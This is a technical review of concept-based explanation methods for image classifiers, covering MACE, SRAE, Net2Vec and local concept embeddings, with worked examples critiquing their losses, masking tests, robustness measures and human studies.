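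Each class has only ten concepts, so their embeddings could all be orthogonal in the 32-dimensional space. But once the positives coincide, the triplet loss stops pushing two concepts apart when the angle between them reaches 60 degrees, and only the other losses could move them further. At that angle, half the length of one embedding still lies along the other, so anyone who treats MACE's concepts as independent directions should measure the angles first.

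### Why duplicates can survive

The choice of triplets matters as much as the margin. Schroff and colleagues found that training on the negatives closest to the anchor can make the network give every picture the same embedding. To avoid this, they used "semi-hard" negatives, as MACE does. These lie further from the anchor than the positive does, but by less than the margin.

This rule may fail to separate the concepts that most need it. Suppose two fox concepts both respond to the head and have almost the same embedding. For an anchor from one concept, the other's embedding may be closer than the positive. It then isn't semi-hard, so the selection skips it, and training would not push the two concepts apart.

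*Hard negative examples are hard, but useful* (Xuan, Stylianou and colleagues, 2020) examines why training fails on such close negatives. One cause is the rescaling to length 1, which cancels much of the correction when two vectors nearly coincide. Another is that changing the network's weights moves nearby points together, so a step that pulls the anchor towards its positive also pulls the negative. The proposed remedy is to drop the pull towards the positive for these triplets and keep only the push away from the negative. In searches for pictures of the same class, the share with a correct top result rose from 67.9% with semi-hard negatives to 73.4% on photographs of cars, and from 56.7% to 57.7% on birds. These embeddings describe whole pictures, so the gain might not carry over to concepts, but the remedy addresses the situation that would leave MACE with duplicates.

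Kumar and colleagues observed repeated patterns among the learned concepts and removed the repetitions from a supplementary figure. Concepts can repeat even when their embeddings are well separated, because the loss acts on the embeddings and not directly on the maps. For example, the embedding generator can give two maps of the same head embeddings that point in different directions if one map includes a little more of the neck.

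Without the triplet loss, all ten maps of a class could highlight the head, as long as their embeddings still carried the information required for the other losses. But ten different vectors that are the same for every picture would satisfy the triplet loss alone, so the relevance estimator and the output generator are needed to keep the embeddings informative.

The triplet loss also treats every picture of a class as an example of every concept in that class. If a fox's head is hidden behind a tree, training still pulls the picture's "ear" embedding towards those of pictures with visible fox ears. This makes the embeddings more uniform but weakens them as evidence that an ear is present.

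### Relevance as a learned score

The relevance estimator multiplies the embedding eⱼₖ of concept j for class k by 32 learned weights θⱼₖ and adds the products:

rⱼₖ = θⱼₖ · eⱼₖ

The sum of the relevances of all concepts then gives an estimate of the classifier's probability for class k:

probability = σ(r₁ₖ + r₂ₖ + … + r_Cₖ), where σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ)

Here C is the number of concepts. Suppose "ear" has a relevance of 2, "background" 1 and "legs" −1.5. The sum is 1.5, so the estimated probability of "fox" is 0.82. Without the ear, the sum would be −0.5 and the probability 0.38. The relevance scores are easy to read because they add up, and unlike TCAV's score, they differ from picture to picture.

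The weights θ come from a second loss. Kumar and colleagues describe it as the cross-entropy between the classifier's probability f and the estimate, and print it as:

L = −Σ f · log σ(Σⱼ rⱼₖ)

The printed formula contains only half of the cross-entropy for a yes-or-no question. The other half, −(1 − f) · log(1 − σ), penalises estimates that are too high. Suppose the classifier gives a picture a 10% probability of being a fox. The printed formula gives a loss of 0.23 for an accurate estimate of 0.1 and only 0.01 for a badly wrong estimate of 0.9. With both halves, the losses are 0.33 and 2.08. Kumar and colleagues report that most concepts have negative relevance for an incorrect class. The full loss should produce this result, but the printed half never pushes a score down, so they may have trained with both halves.

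Only this loss trains the weights θ, which are needed to compute the relevance scores, but it constrains only the sum of those scores. If foxes in the pictures almost always show both ears and muzzle, relevances of 3 and 0 fit as well as 1.5 and 1.5. A second training run could therefore divide the relevance differently and reproduce the classifier's probabilities equally well. This makes the relevance of a single concept less certain than the sum, especially for parts that usually appear together.

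### Feeding the concepts back

The output generator tests whether the embeddings contain the information the classifier needs. A dense layer takes all the embeddings and estimates z, the output of the classifier's first dense layer. This estimate, z̃, passes through the remaining layers of the classifier. With ten classes, ten concepts per class and 32 numbers per embedding, the layer estimates the 4,096 values of z in VGG-16 from 3,200 numbers. Because the layer uses embeddings from every class, MACE trains the classes jointly, whereas PACE trains its autoencoders independently.

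Two losses train this step. The L2 loss is the squared distance between z and z̃. The other is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the class probabilities p computed from z̃ differ from the probabilities q computed from z:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p · log(p/q)

The divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are equal. If the classifier gives two classes 0.9 and 0.1 and the estimate gives each 0.5, the divergence is 0.5 · log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 · log(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.51.

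Using either loss alone can lead to a bad estimate of z. Suppose z is (10, 1) and only the second number affects the prediction. The estimate (10, 0) changes the prediction, but its squared error is only 1. The estimate (7, 1) leaves the prediction unchanged, but its squared error is 9, so the L2 loss alone would rank it as worse. The KL loss alone would be zero for (−50, 1), because the prediction is unchanged, even though this estimate is far from the classifier's actual internal state.

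Kumar and colleagues tested this by training one model without the L2 loss and another without the KL loss, each for 50 epochs. In both cases, masking the concepts changed the probability of the true class by a clearly different amount than with the full method, and they conclude that faithfulness needs both losses. They did not test the triplet loss this way. The test also provides little evidence about ResNet-50, whose standard form has only one dense layer. In that model, z already consists of the class scores, so both losses compare nearly the same thing.

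The output generator provides stronger evidence for the embeddings than for the relevance scores, because its weights are separate from θ. A relevance of 2 for "ear" describes how the relevance estimator uses the ear embedding, but the classifier's dense layers might use the same information differently. One could test this by replacing the ear embedding with an average one, passing the result through the output generator and the classifier, and checking whether the probability of "fox" falls as much as the relevance predicts.

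### Explaining other classes

Unlike PACE, MACE has no stored concept vectors to compare its embeddings with. Every concept produces an embedding for every picture, even if nothing in the picture resembles the concept. Kumar and colleagues instead look for concepts with positive relevance. This combines presence and relevance in one number, so a negative score can mean that the concept is missing or that it is visible and counts against the class. A score near zero can mean that the concept is visible but doesn't matter.

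MACE can explain why a classifier gave some probability to a wrong class. For a picture of a wolf, the second most probable class was "fox", and the only fox concept with positive relevance was the legs. A picture of a zebra activated a tiger concept for stripes. In a picture of a horse, the German shepherd's "ears and eyes" concept highlighted bulges on the horse's body, which Kumar and colleagues attribute to the bulges' colour. The highlighted region alone can't show whether the classifier confused the bulges with ears or the error was only in MACE's map.

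Kumar and colleagues also compared relevance scores across all test pictures. Every concept scored higher on average for pictures of its own class than for other pictures. The lower the classifier ranked a class, the larger the share of its concepts with below-average relevance. Both results are in the expected direction, but training had already fitted the sum of the scores to the classifier's probabilities. The results show that this fit carries over to test pictures, but they would look much the same if relevance were wrongly divided among the concepts.

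### The masking test

For their main experiments, Kumar and colleagues fine-tuned VGG-16 and ResNet-50 networks, already trained on ImageNet, on ten of the 50 animal classes in AWA2, with about 400 pictures per class. They report accuracies of 92.7% and 96.5%. MACE then learned ten concepts for each class.

The MACE paper measured faithfulness by removing the regions that MACE had marked and recording how far the predicted class's probability fell. Removing only the ears hardly changed it, because the classifier could still use the other parts. The paper therefore thresholded each concept map to make a mask, combined the masks of all the concepts, and removed the whole area. It repeated the test with the heat maps of other methods and with random combinations of activation maps. MACE's masks caused the largest drop at every threshold.

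The comparison would be convincing if all the masks covered the same area, but Kumar and colleagues don't report the areas. Using the same threshold doesn't make them equal, because MACE's mask combines up to ten maps. If each of ten maps covered 15% of the image and they overlapped at random, together they would cover 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 80%, compared with 15% for a single heat map. Some of MACE's concepts are also backgrounds, so the combined mask can remove both the animal and its surroundings, which would lower almost any classifier's confidence.

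A fairer control removes a random region of equal size. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) uses a similar control, deleting the same number of randomly chosen items. The random masks in MACE's test provide such a control only if their areas match.

The combined mask also doesn't depend on the relevance scores: it removes a concept with a relevance of 3 and one with a relevance of 0.1 in the same way. Even a perfect result therefore wouldn't show that MACE ranks its concepts correctly. Removing concepts one at a time, starting with the most relevant, and comparing the results with removal in random order would test the ranking.

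More generally, removing part of a picture may lower the classifier's confidence even if that part was unimportant, because a photograph with large blanks is unlike anything the classifier saw in training. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), a response to this problem by Hooker and colleagues. ROAR removes the regions marked as important from the data, trains a new classifier on what is left, and compares its accuracy with that of a classifier trained on randomly masked pictures. Each measurement requires a full training run.

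Retraining creates another problem, because the network can learn to identify the class from the shape of the mask, such as a fox from a fox-shaped hole. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) introduced ROAD, which avoids retraining and takes 99% less time than ROAR. According to *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024), ROAD hides the outline of the holes by filling them with values interpolated from the surrounding pixels and adding noise. *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024) instead proposes training the classifier on a mixture of intact pictures and pictures with deleted patches. This makes the classifier familiar with missing patches, and their shape doesn't indicate the class because they are chosen independently of both content and class.

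None of this solves the problem Kumar and colleagues had with the fox's ears. If several parts are each enough for the prediction, removing one has little effect even though the classifier uses it. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) notes that Hooker and colleagues had already recognised this limit of ROAR, which may not distinguish a redundant feature from a meaningless one. The reverse test adds the marked regions to an empty picture, which can show that one ear is enough by itself. But *EvalAttAI* (2023) reports that the two kinds of test appear to contradict each other, because explanations that do well on one do badly on the other. A good result on one masking test is therefore limited evidence, even with matched areas.

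### Stability and robustness

Kumar and colleagues call a concept stable if it marks the same thing across pictures despite differences in size, position and orientation. They computed the distances between all 50 embeddings of five randomly chosen fox concepts in ten fox pictures. Embeddings of the same concept lay closer together than embeddings of different concepts. The triplet loss trains the embeddings to do this, so the result mainly confirms that training worked, and only for one class. As noted above, the "ear" embedding could stay the same even where no ear is visible. The maps Kumar and colleagues display are better evidence of stability because they mark recognisable parts, such as a wolf's muzzle or a horse's crest, in several pictures, but they are selected examples.

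To test robustness, Kumar and colleagues changed a picture's brightness, contrast or rotation, or added noise, and compared the thresholded maps from before and after. They measured overlap as intersection over union, the area that both maps mark divided by the area that at least one marks. They compared MACE with Grad-CAM and its variant Grad-CAM++, and found that even slight noise visibly changed the explanations of popular methods.

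This measure also depends on area. If two unrelated masks each cover a share s of the picture at random, their expected overlap gives a score of about s/(2 − s). This is 0.67 for masks that cover 80% of the picture and 0.08 for masks that cover 15%. A method with large maps can therefore look robust without responding to the same features in both pictures.

Rotation is also a problem, because when the image is rotated, a map that correctly follows the ear rotates with it and overlaps less with the original map. The formula as printed compares the two maps without rotating one of them back, so it rewards maps that stay in place.

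### What viewers preferred

Kumar and colleagues also asked people which explanation helped them better understand the classifier's prediction. Each participant saw ten pictures, each with maps from five methods, plus two repeats to check for consistency. Forty-one people answered the repeated questions consistently, which gave 410 votes.

| Method | Share of votes |
|---|---|
| MACE | 48.29% |
| Excitation Backpropagation | 40.73% |
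| Grad-CAM++ | 9.51% |
| Grad-CAM | 1.21% |
| VisCNN (pixel gradients) | 0.24% |

The gap between the top two methods may be due to chance. The percentages correspond to 198 and 167 votes. If each of these 365 votes had been a coin toss, the standard deviation of MACE's share would be 2.6 percentage points. MACE received 54.2% of them, which is 1.6 standard deviations above one half and below the usual threshold of about 2. The votes also come from only 41 people, each of whom probably had consistent preferences, so the true uncertainty is larger. The lead of both methods over the other three is much clearer.

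A preference vote can't show faithfulness, as the runner-up, Excitation Backpropagation, illustrates. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) showed that its maps barely depend on the network's later layers, which make the final decision. The method starts from a class score and passes it backwards layer by layer, keeping only positive contributions. Each step therefore multiplies the scores by a matrix of non-negative numbers, and over many layers the product of these matrices approaches one whose columns all point in the same direction.

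For example, a matrix product with the rows (1, 1) and (2, 2) turns the starting scores (3, 0) into (3, 6) and (0, 5) into (5, 10). After rescaling, the two maps are identical, although they started from different classes. Sixt and colleagues observed this convergence on both VGG-16 and ResNet-50, the networks that Kumar and colleagues used. Two fifths of the votes went to a method whose maps would hardly change if someone replaced the weights in the last layers with random numbers. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) argues more modestly that such maps show what input information the decision uses but don't score its importance. Even on that reading, a viewer can't learn from the maps why the network chose "wolf" over "fox".

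Asking people to use explanations in a task would be more informative than asking which ones they prefer. *CRAFT*, a later paper on a concept-based method that factorises activations, measured how useful its explanations were to people and reported significant improvements in two of three test scenarios.

### Pruned concepts

All of these experiments used the concepts that remained after a selection. MACE produces some concepts that Kumar and colleagues considered meaningless, and they removed a concept if it met any of four conditions:

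- More than five of the ten pictures with the highest relevance for the concept belonged to other classes.
- The concept had positive relevance for more than half of the test pictures.
- Its map covered, on average, 95% of the picture.
- Fewer than 5% of the pictures of its own class had positive relevance.

They then trained MACE further with the remaining concepts. The conditions for keeping a concept are lenient enough to allow one whose map covers 90% of the picture, or one that counts against its own class in 94% of that class's pictures. They also allow near-duplicates, because none of them compares concepts with each other.

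The second condition also affects the relevance results, because it uses the test pictures to remove concepts that score positively for many classes. When the remaining concepts score higher for their own class than for others on the same pictures, part of that difference may come from this selection. Using separate pictures for pruning would have avoided this.

Kumar and colleagues trained VGG-16 on ten classes from Places365, a collection of scene photographs, with about 5,000 pictures per class. The same procedure removed most concepts, leaving only two or three useful ones out of ten per class, including the seats and ceiling lights of an aeroplane cabin and the curved steps of an amphitheatre. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the classifier needed few concepts because the classes were so different from each other. If so, MACE should keep more concepts when the scenes are harder to tell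 apart, such as different kinds of bedroom. But the embedding generator may also work less well for scenes. A dense network has to learn each arrangement of parts separately, and seats and lights can appear almost anywhere in a picture, whereas a fox's ears are usually above its legs.

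## The Sparse Reconstruction Autoencoder: keeping only what the prediction needs

The Sparse Reconstruction Autoencoder (SRAE) learns only five concepts for each class, and its training objective is meant to keep irrelevant information out of them. MACE, which came three years later, learns ten and then prunes the useless ones. *Embedding Deep Networks into Visual Explanations* (Qi, Khorram and Li, 2017) introduced SRAE, and an extended journal version with a human study followed in 2021.

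### Five numbers for each class

SRAE trains a small explanation network attached to one layer of a classifier, without changing the classifier. In the main experiments, that layer is the first dense layer of a VGG network, which outputs 4,096 numbers for each picture. The explanation network reduces these to 800, then 100, then five. Qi and colleagues call the resulting five-dimensional concept space the explanation space, and each of its dimensions an x-feature. A weighted sum of the five x-features estimates the class score. For one picture of a European goldfinch, an x-feature for golden feathers contributed 63.1 to the score and one for the red forehead contributed 15.2. People named these x-features by looking at heat maps, because training uses no concept labels.

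An x-feature is a single number for the whole image, so it doesn't show where a concept appears. Unlike PACE, SRAE therefore needs a separate method to trace a concept back to pixels. Qi and colleagues chose Excitation Backpropagation, which came second in MACE's preference vote, because its maps are less blurry than Grad-CAM's.

Five numbers are unlikely to be enough for hundreds of class scores, so each class has its own explanation network, as in PACE. In each network, the layers that reduce 4,096 numbers to five contain about 3.4 million weights. The total for 200 classes is 671 million, almost five times as many as in the classifier.

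### Recovering the score

The training objective has three terms. The first measures how well the x-features predict the classifier's score ŷ over M training pictures:

L_faithful = (1/M) Σᵢ (v · E⁽ⁱ⁾ − ŷ⁽ⁱ⁾)²

Here E⁽ⁱ⁾ holds the five x-features of picture i, and v holds their learned weights. The scores of other classes don't affect this score because it comes before softmax, the step that turns all class scores into probabilities.

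This term alone has a useless solution in which one x-feature copies the score, so the explanation amounts to "this is a goldfinch because its goldfinch score is high". Less obvious solutions are no better. Suppose the score is f + g, where f measures how red the forehead is and g measures how golden the feathers are. The concepts 2f − g and 2g − f also add up to the score. But the first concept grows when the forehead is redder or the feathers are duller, and people have no name for that pattern.

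### Reconstructing only some features

To enrich the x-features, SRAE adds a decoder that estimates the layer's 4,096 numbers from them. A copy of the score would be a poor basis for this. However, most of the 4,096 numbers may have little to do with goldfinches, and reconstructing them all would fill the x-features with irrelevant information. The second term therefore uses a penalty that lets the decoder give up on some of them:

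L_reconstruct = (1/S) Σₖ log(1 + q · Qₖ)

Qₖ = (1/M) Σᵢ (Z̃ₖ⁽ⁱ⁾ − Zₖ⁽ⁱ⁾)²

S is the number of features in the layer, Zₖ is the value of feature k, and Z̃ₖ is the decoder's estimate. Qₖ is the average squared error for feature k, and q sets how quickly the penalty levels off. With q = 1, raising Qₖ from 0 to 1 adds 0.69 to the feature's penalty, but raising it from 100 to 101 adds only 0.01. An ordinary squared loss would increase by the same amount in both cases.

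For example, suppose a layer has two features, "crown" and "sky". The crown value is always 1 above or below its average, the sky value is 10 above or below, and all combinations are equally common. The class score rises or falls by 5 with the crown and ignores the sky. If there is only one concept, and it can store only one of the two features, the errors are:

| | Concept stores sky | Concept stores crown |
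|---|---|---|
| Score error | 25 | 0 |
| Ordinary reconstruction loss | 0.5 | 50 |
| Log penalty, q = 1 | 0.35 | 2.31 |
| Score error + ordinary loss | 25.5 | 50 |
| Score error + log penalty | 25.35 | 2.31 |

An ordinary autoencoder keeps the sky, which varies most, and its concept doesn't help explain the score. Adding the score error to the objective doesn't change this, because losing the sky would add 50 to the total. With the log penalty, losing the sky adds only 2.31, so minimizing the combined objective keeps the crown instead.

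The log penalty does not identify relevant features by itself. Without the score error, minimizing it would also keep the sky instead of the crown. It only limits how much a dropped feature adds to the loss. Giving the ordinary loss a weight of 0.1 would also keep the crown here, since the total would be 25.05 for dropping the crown and 5 for dropping the sky. But if the sky varied by 100 instead of 10, dropping it would add 500 even at that weight, whereas the full log penalty would rise only to 4.6. The log penalty therefore makes the result less dependent on the scale of irrelevant features.

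SRAE limits how many of its inputs the decoder has to reconstruct, unlike a sparse autoencoder, which limits how many units of its code are active at once.

### The pull-away term

The third term penalises x-features that duplicate each other. Qi and colleagues took this "pull-away term" from work on generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce realistic images:

L_pull-away = 1/(n(n − 1)) · Σₗ Σⱼ≠ₗ ( Eₗ · Eⱼ / (|Eₗ| |Eⱼ|) )²

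Here n is the number of x-features, and Eₗ lists the values of x-feature l over all training pictures. The fraction is the cosine similarity of two such lists. If one x-feature has the values (2, 1, 0, 0) over four pictures and another has (1, 2, 0, 0), their cosine is 0.8 and its square is 0.64. If the second x-feature has the values (0, 0, 1, 2) instead, the penalty is zero. This penalty reaches zero only at a right angle, whereas MACE's triplet loss can reach zero at 60 degrees.

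The term compares which pictures two x-features respond to, not where in the picture they respond. Golden feathers and a red forehead are different parts of a goldfinch, but they usually appear in the same pictures. The term would therefore heavily penalize two x-features that respond strongly to those pictures and hardly at all to others, even if one represents the feathers and the other the forehead.

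The full objective is the sum of the three terms, with a weight β on the second and η on the third:

L = L_faithful + β · L_reconstruct + η · L_pull-away

Even together, the three terms don't guarantee concepts that people can recognise. Suppose that f and g from the earlier example vary independently around zero by the same amount. The pair 2f − g and 2g − f then has a cosine of −0.8, so the pull-away term penalises it. But the pair f + g and f − g has a cosine of 0. Its first member equals the score, and a decoder can recover f and g from the pair. All three terms are therefore zero, as they are for f and g themselves, so the objective doesn't favour "forehead" and "feathers" over their sum and difference.

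### The same ideas in later methods

Several of these ideas recur in later methods, though the similarities don't show that one method derives from another. *Scalable Concept Extraction in Industry 4.0* groups ConceptSHAP, PACE and MACE as methods that train an encoder to map into a lower-dimensional space, which SRAE also does. Like SRAE, PACE trains a separate autoencoder for each class and penalizes similar concepts, but it applies the penalty to concept vectors rather than lists of activations.

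MACE's relevance scores add up to an estimate of the classifier's output, as SRAE's contributions do. But MACE's L2 loss pushes it to reconstruct every value of the classifier's internal state, while SRAE's log penalty lets it leave some unreconstructed. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021), a retrospective by the Oregon State University group that developed SRAE, notes that SRAE's measure of faithfulness resembles the later "completeness" measure of ConceptSHAP. Both measure whether the concepts are enough to reproduce the classifier's predictions.

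### Tests on birds and rooms

Qi and colleagues first tested SRAE on CUB-200-2011, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species, with VGG-19 as the classifier. Each explanation network learned from 50 pictures of its own species and 8,000 of others. They also explained a VGG-16 classifier on ten kinds of room from Places365, with 4,000 pictures of each kind and 20,000 of other scenes.

The comparison methods leave out parts of the objective, which shows what those parts contribute. One network learns only to predict the score, a second combines score prediction with ordinary reconstruction, and a third learns by reconstruction alone. Lasso, a standard method for selecting features, predicts the score directly from a few of the 4,096 numbers.

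The table shows the results for birds in the 2017 version. "Same class" is the share of test results where the top class stays the same when the estimated score replaces the real one. "Map overlap" measures the correlation between the heat maps of different x-features. It is 0 for uncorrelated maps and would be 2.76 for five identical ones. The last column converts the published locality measure, an entropy, into the approximate number of bird parts each heat map covers.

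| Method | Same class | Map overlap | Parts per map |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRAE | 99.99% | 0.66 | 7.2 |
| Score only | 100.0% | 0.98 | 11.4 |
| Score and full reconstruction | 99.98% | 0.88 | 9.0 |
| Reconstruction only | 69.28% | 0.63 | 8.4 |
| Lasso | 71.53% | 1.21 | 8.2 |

Reconstruction alone loses much of what the classifier needs, as in the example with the sky. But once the score is part of the objective, full reconstruction barely reduces faithfulness. SRAE's advantage over this full-reconstruction method is that its maps are more distinct and more local. As Qi and colleagues describe it, the full-reconstruction method has no pull-away term, so the comparison can't separate the effect of that term from the effect of selective reconstruction.

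Lasso selected an average of 232 features, but its mean error on test pictures was still 1.03, compared with 0.17 for SRAE's five mixtures. Scores usually range from 0 to 50. Lasso's failure suggests that no small set of individual neurons determines the score.

Each map covers seven of the 15 parts marked in CUB, which is not very local. The retrospective attributes this partly to the labels, because six of the 15 parts are on the bird's small head and a smooth heat map easily spreads across several of them. The 4,096 original features also cover about seven parts each, so SRAE could hardly have done better at this layer.

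The benefit was smaller for rooms. SRAE kept the same top class in 94.79% of test results, against 94.86% for the score-only network. Its maps overlapped less but covered about 15 kinds of object, compared with 16 for the score-only network. Qi and colleagues point out that a map of a bed may count as covering the bed, its blanket and its pillows separately, which makes this measure less informative for rooms.

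They also tested whether the highlighted regions were enough for classification. For 30 bird species, they blacked out every pixel below 5% of a map's highest value, filled the gaps with an inpainting algorithm, and classified the result. Accuracy was 88.0% with intact pictures, 84.3% with the maps of the five x-features, and 67.4% with a single Excitation Backpropagation map of the class score. As in MACE's masking test, the visible areas may differ in size. Five maps together probably leave more of the bird visible than one, which may explain part of the difference in accuracy.

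### Learning to tell gulls apart

In the human study, people without expert knowledge had to distinguish several visually similar kinds of gull. According to *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers*, their accuracy rose from 56% to 72% when they also saw SRAE's visualisations. Qi and colleagues report that the method also outperformed explanations with a single heat map.

The same approach did not improve participants' accuracy on four categories of breast cancer cells. Even without explanations, they did almost as well as the network after a short learning period. Explanations can therefore raise people's accuracy only if the task is hard enough for them, so the gull result may not carry over to easier tasks.

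The gull study shows that the x-features can teach people something useful about gulls, which matters if a network has learned patterns that experts don't yet know. It is weaker evidence that people understood the classifier, because a map that happens to highlight a distinctive wing tip would help them even if the network relied on the beak. The retrospective suggests asking people to predict what networks of varying quality will do, rather than relying on their trust. In many of the group's studies, simple heat maps increased trust without improving such predictions, and sometimes made the predictions worse.

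### Naming the x-features

Hamidi-Haines, Qi and colleagues (2018), in *Interactive Naming for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, examined whether people could name the x-features. For each picture from 12 bird species, they selected the smallest set of x-features that supplied at least 90% of the positive part of the score. This left between 1.2 and 2.9 heat maps per picture on average, depending on the species. Five annotators then grouped the maps into concepts and named them.

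For most species, about 20% to 40% of the maps remained unnamed. Some highlighted the edge of the picture or an unclear piece of background, and others made sense but had too few similar maps to form a group. Annotators largely agreed on which maps could be named, so the unnamed maps don't just reflect individual taste. Most annotators could name at least one map for the vast majority of pictures, but they could name all the maps for fewer than half.

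A name also didn't always apply to the whole x-feature. For each x-feature, Hamidi-Haines and colleagues calculated the share of named maps that had the most common name. This share averaged 77% for red-winged blackbirds but only 37% for common terns, so labelling each tern x-feature with its most common name would be wrong for most of its maps.

The downy woodpecker shows how such mixtures can arise. Only males have a red spot on the head. One x-feature highlighted this spot in males but stripes on the head and body in females. If either pattern is enough for the classifier, a single x-feature meaning "red spot or stripes" predicts the score perfectly and leaves the other x-features free. The pull-away term can't prevent this because it compares x-features with each other and doesn't measure whether each one stands for a single pattern.

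## Net2Vec and local concept embeddings: can one vector stand for a concept?

One of SRAE's woodpecker x-features combined two patterns. The reverse problem arises when a network represents one human concept in several ways. For example, the feature vectors of a car ten metres away and a car on the horizon may have little in common. Methods such as PACE, which detect a concept by measuring similarity to a concept vector, assume that the concept's examples lie near one point or direction. Supervised methods can test this assumption because they start from pictures in which people have marked the concept.

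### One weight for each filter

In *Net2Vec* (2018), Fong and Vedaldi learned concept vectors from Broden, a dataset of more than 60,000 images labelled for 1,197 concepts, including colours, materials, objects and scenes. For 682 of these concepts, the labels also show which pixels belong to the concept. Most of the experiments use AlexNet, a convolutional network with fewer layers than VGG-16, and leave it unchanged.

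A concept vector in Net2Vec has one weight for each filter of a layer, where a filter is a convolution kernel together with the channel it produces. To segment a picture, the method first turns each channel into a yes-or-no map. Filter k counts as active at a position if its activation exceeds a threshold Tₖ, which it does at only 0.5% of all positions in the dataset. The method then adds up the weights of the active filters:

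M(x) = σ(Σₖ wₖ · [Aₖ(x) > Tₖ])

The bracket is 1 if the filter is active and 0 otherwise, and σ is the same function MACE uses to turn a sum into a probability. A position counts as part of the concept if M is above 0.5, which means the sum is positive. With the weights 2, 1 and −1.5, a position where only the first and third filters are active has a sum of 0.5, so it counts as part of the concept. A position where only the second and third are active has a sum of −0.5, so it doesn't.

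Training adjusts the weights until the predicted area matches the marked one. Most concepts cover only a small part of a picture, so the loss counts their pixels more heavily. If dogs cover 10% of the pixels on average, each dog pixel counts nine times as much as a background pixel. Without this correction, predicting "no dog" everywhere would be right for 90% of the pixels.

Net2Vec can also learn a vector to detect whether the concept occurs anywhere in the picture. It averages each channel over all positions, takes a sum of the averages weighted by the vector's entries, and adds a constant. Unlike TCAV's direction, this vector has the same weight for a channel at every position.

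The two tasks produce different vectors for the same concept. For segmentation, the nearest neighbours of "dog" were "cat" (cosine similarity 0.81) and "horse" (0.73). For classification, they were "muzzle" (0.73) and "paw" (0.65). A muzzle is good evidence that a picture contains a dog, but a muzzle detector would miss most of the dog's pixels. A network therefore doesn't have a single "dog" vector that every method would find.

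### One filter or a combination

An earlier method, Network Dissection, looked for the single filter that best matches each concept. Fong and Vedaldi compared this filter with the learned combination of filters on images not used for training. In AlexNet's first layer, the combination segmented 91.6% of the concepts at least as well as the best single filter. In the fifth and last convolutional layer, this share was 75.7%. For classification, the share was between 85.0% and 90.2% in all five layers.

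On average, combining filters improved results by a factor of two to four in networks trained with class labels and five to six in networks trained without them. Combinations did up to four times better even for colours, which seem simple enough for one filter.

The exceptions are mostly due to a lack of training data. In the last layer, the combination did worse than the single filter on 133 classification concepts, and 103 of these had at most 20 positive training examples. With so few images, more than 200 weights can fit accidental details of the examples. In segmentation, very small objects also caused failures.

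Most concepts need only some of the filters. When Fong and Vedaldi kept the filters with the largest weights and retrained, segmentation performance peaked at eight filters for materials and parts, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. Most kinds of concept needed about 50 filters for classification. The same filter can also help represent several concepts. Filter 66 in the last layer responds to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows, so its activation alone isn't enough to identify the animal.

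Single filters also miss many examples altogether. Network Dissection scores a filter by intersection over union (IoU), the measure used in MACE's robustness test, but computes it over the pixels of all pictures together. Fong and Vedaldi computed it for each picture separately and found that the best single filter often scored zero, frequently because it was not active anywhere in the picture. Pooling the pixels hides these misses, which matter when the goal is to tell whether a particular picture contains a concept.

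Net2Vec therefore makes a good case for representing a concept with a vector rather than a single filter. It doesn't show that one vector is enough, and Fong and Vedaldi say the method's main limitation is that it is linear.

### A separate vector for each picture

In *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions*, Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade (2023) fitted a separate vector for each image instead of one for the whole dataset. If the network represents all cars similarly, their local vectors should form one tight group.

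Training on small random groups of pictures would not show whether they do. Suppose 10 out of 100 car pictures show distant cars. The chance that a random group of ten pictures contains seven or more distant cars is less than one in a million, so the more common cars would dominate almost every vector.

For a picture x, the local vector v produces a mask from the activations without first turning them into yes-or-no values:

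P(v; x) = resize(Σₖ vₖ Aₖ(x))

The method enlarges or shrinks this mask and the marked area c to 100 × 100 pixels and minimises a loss over them:

L = −average of [α · σ(P) · c + (1 − α) · (1 − σ(P)) · (1 − c)]

Here c is 1 on the concept's pixels and 0 elsewhere, and α is the share of the picture that the concept doesn't cover. If a car covers 10% of the picture, its pixels and the background pixels have the same total weight, since 0.1 · 0.9 = 0.9 · 0.1. (The published formula lacks the minus sign, which Net2Vec's version has. Without it, training would favour the inverted mask.)

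The optimisation starts with all weights at zero and runs for 50 epochs. It can get stuck because this loss can have several local minima. In one layer of YOLOv5, a convolutional object detector, 73.2% of the masks missed the object completely when the weights started at one, compared with 22.2% when they started at zero.

A good fit to a single picture is weak evidence that the network represents the concept. In VGG-16's 14 × 14 × 512 feature map, one picture provides only 196 positions for fitting 512 weights. If the feature vectors at these positions are linearly independent, then for any mask on that grid, even a meaningless one, some choice of weights reproduces it. Many choices fit equally well, so the local vectors for two pictures of cars can differ even if the cars are the same.

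Mikriukov and colleagues found that the vectors were fairly stable when they added noise to the pictures and fitted new vectors. In the last layer they tested of the convolutional classifier EfficientNet, the old and new vectors had an average correlation of 0.95 for very slight noise and 0.62 for noise with a standard deviation of 10% of the maximum pixel value.

A local vector also depends on the background, because it only has to separate the object from the rest of one picture. Fur may be enough to distinguish a cat from a sofa but not from a dog, so the same cat would get a different vector in each setting. Mikriukov and colleagues use this to search for similar scenes, so that the vector of a cat beside a monitor retrieves other cats beside monitors. But because the background also changes the vectors, their spread overstates how much the concept itself varies.

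### Sub-concepts and confusion

The main experiments use 3,212 marked areas in 2,382 pictures from MS COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. The areas cover 19 kinds of people, vehicles and animals. Mikriukov and colleagues tested six networks, three convolutional and three based at least partly on transformers, and grouped the local vectors by hierarchical clustering. This method starts with every vector as its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters whose union adds least to the spread within clusters. The result is a tree, which must be cut to give a usable number of groups.

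When Mikriukov and colleagues cut the tree for "car", they found groups of near, mid-distance and distant cars in the two object detectors, but only near and mid-distance cars in the four classifiers. They suggest that this is because the classifiers learned from ImageNet, where the main object tends to fill the picture, and because the classifiers' deep layers have coarse grids. Vectors for "person" grouped partly by activity, such as tennis, skiing or surfing, which may reflect the courts, snow and waves as much as the people.

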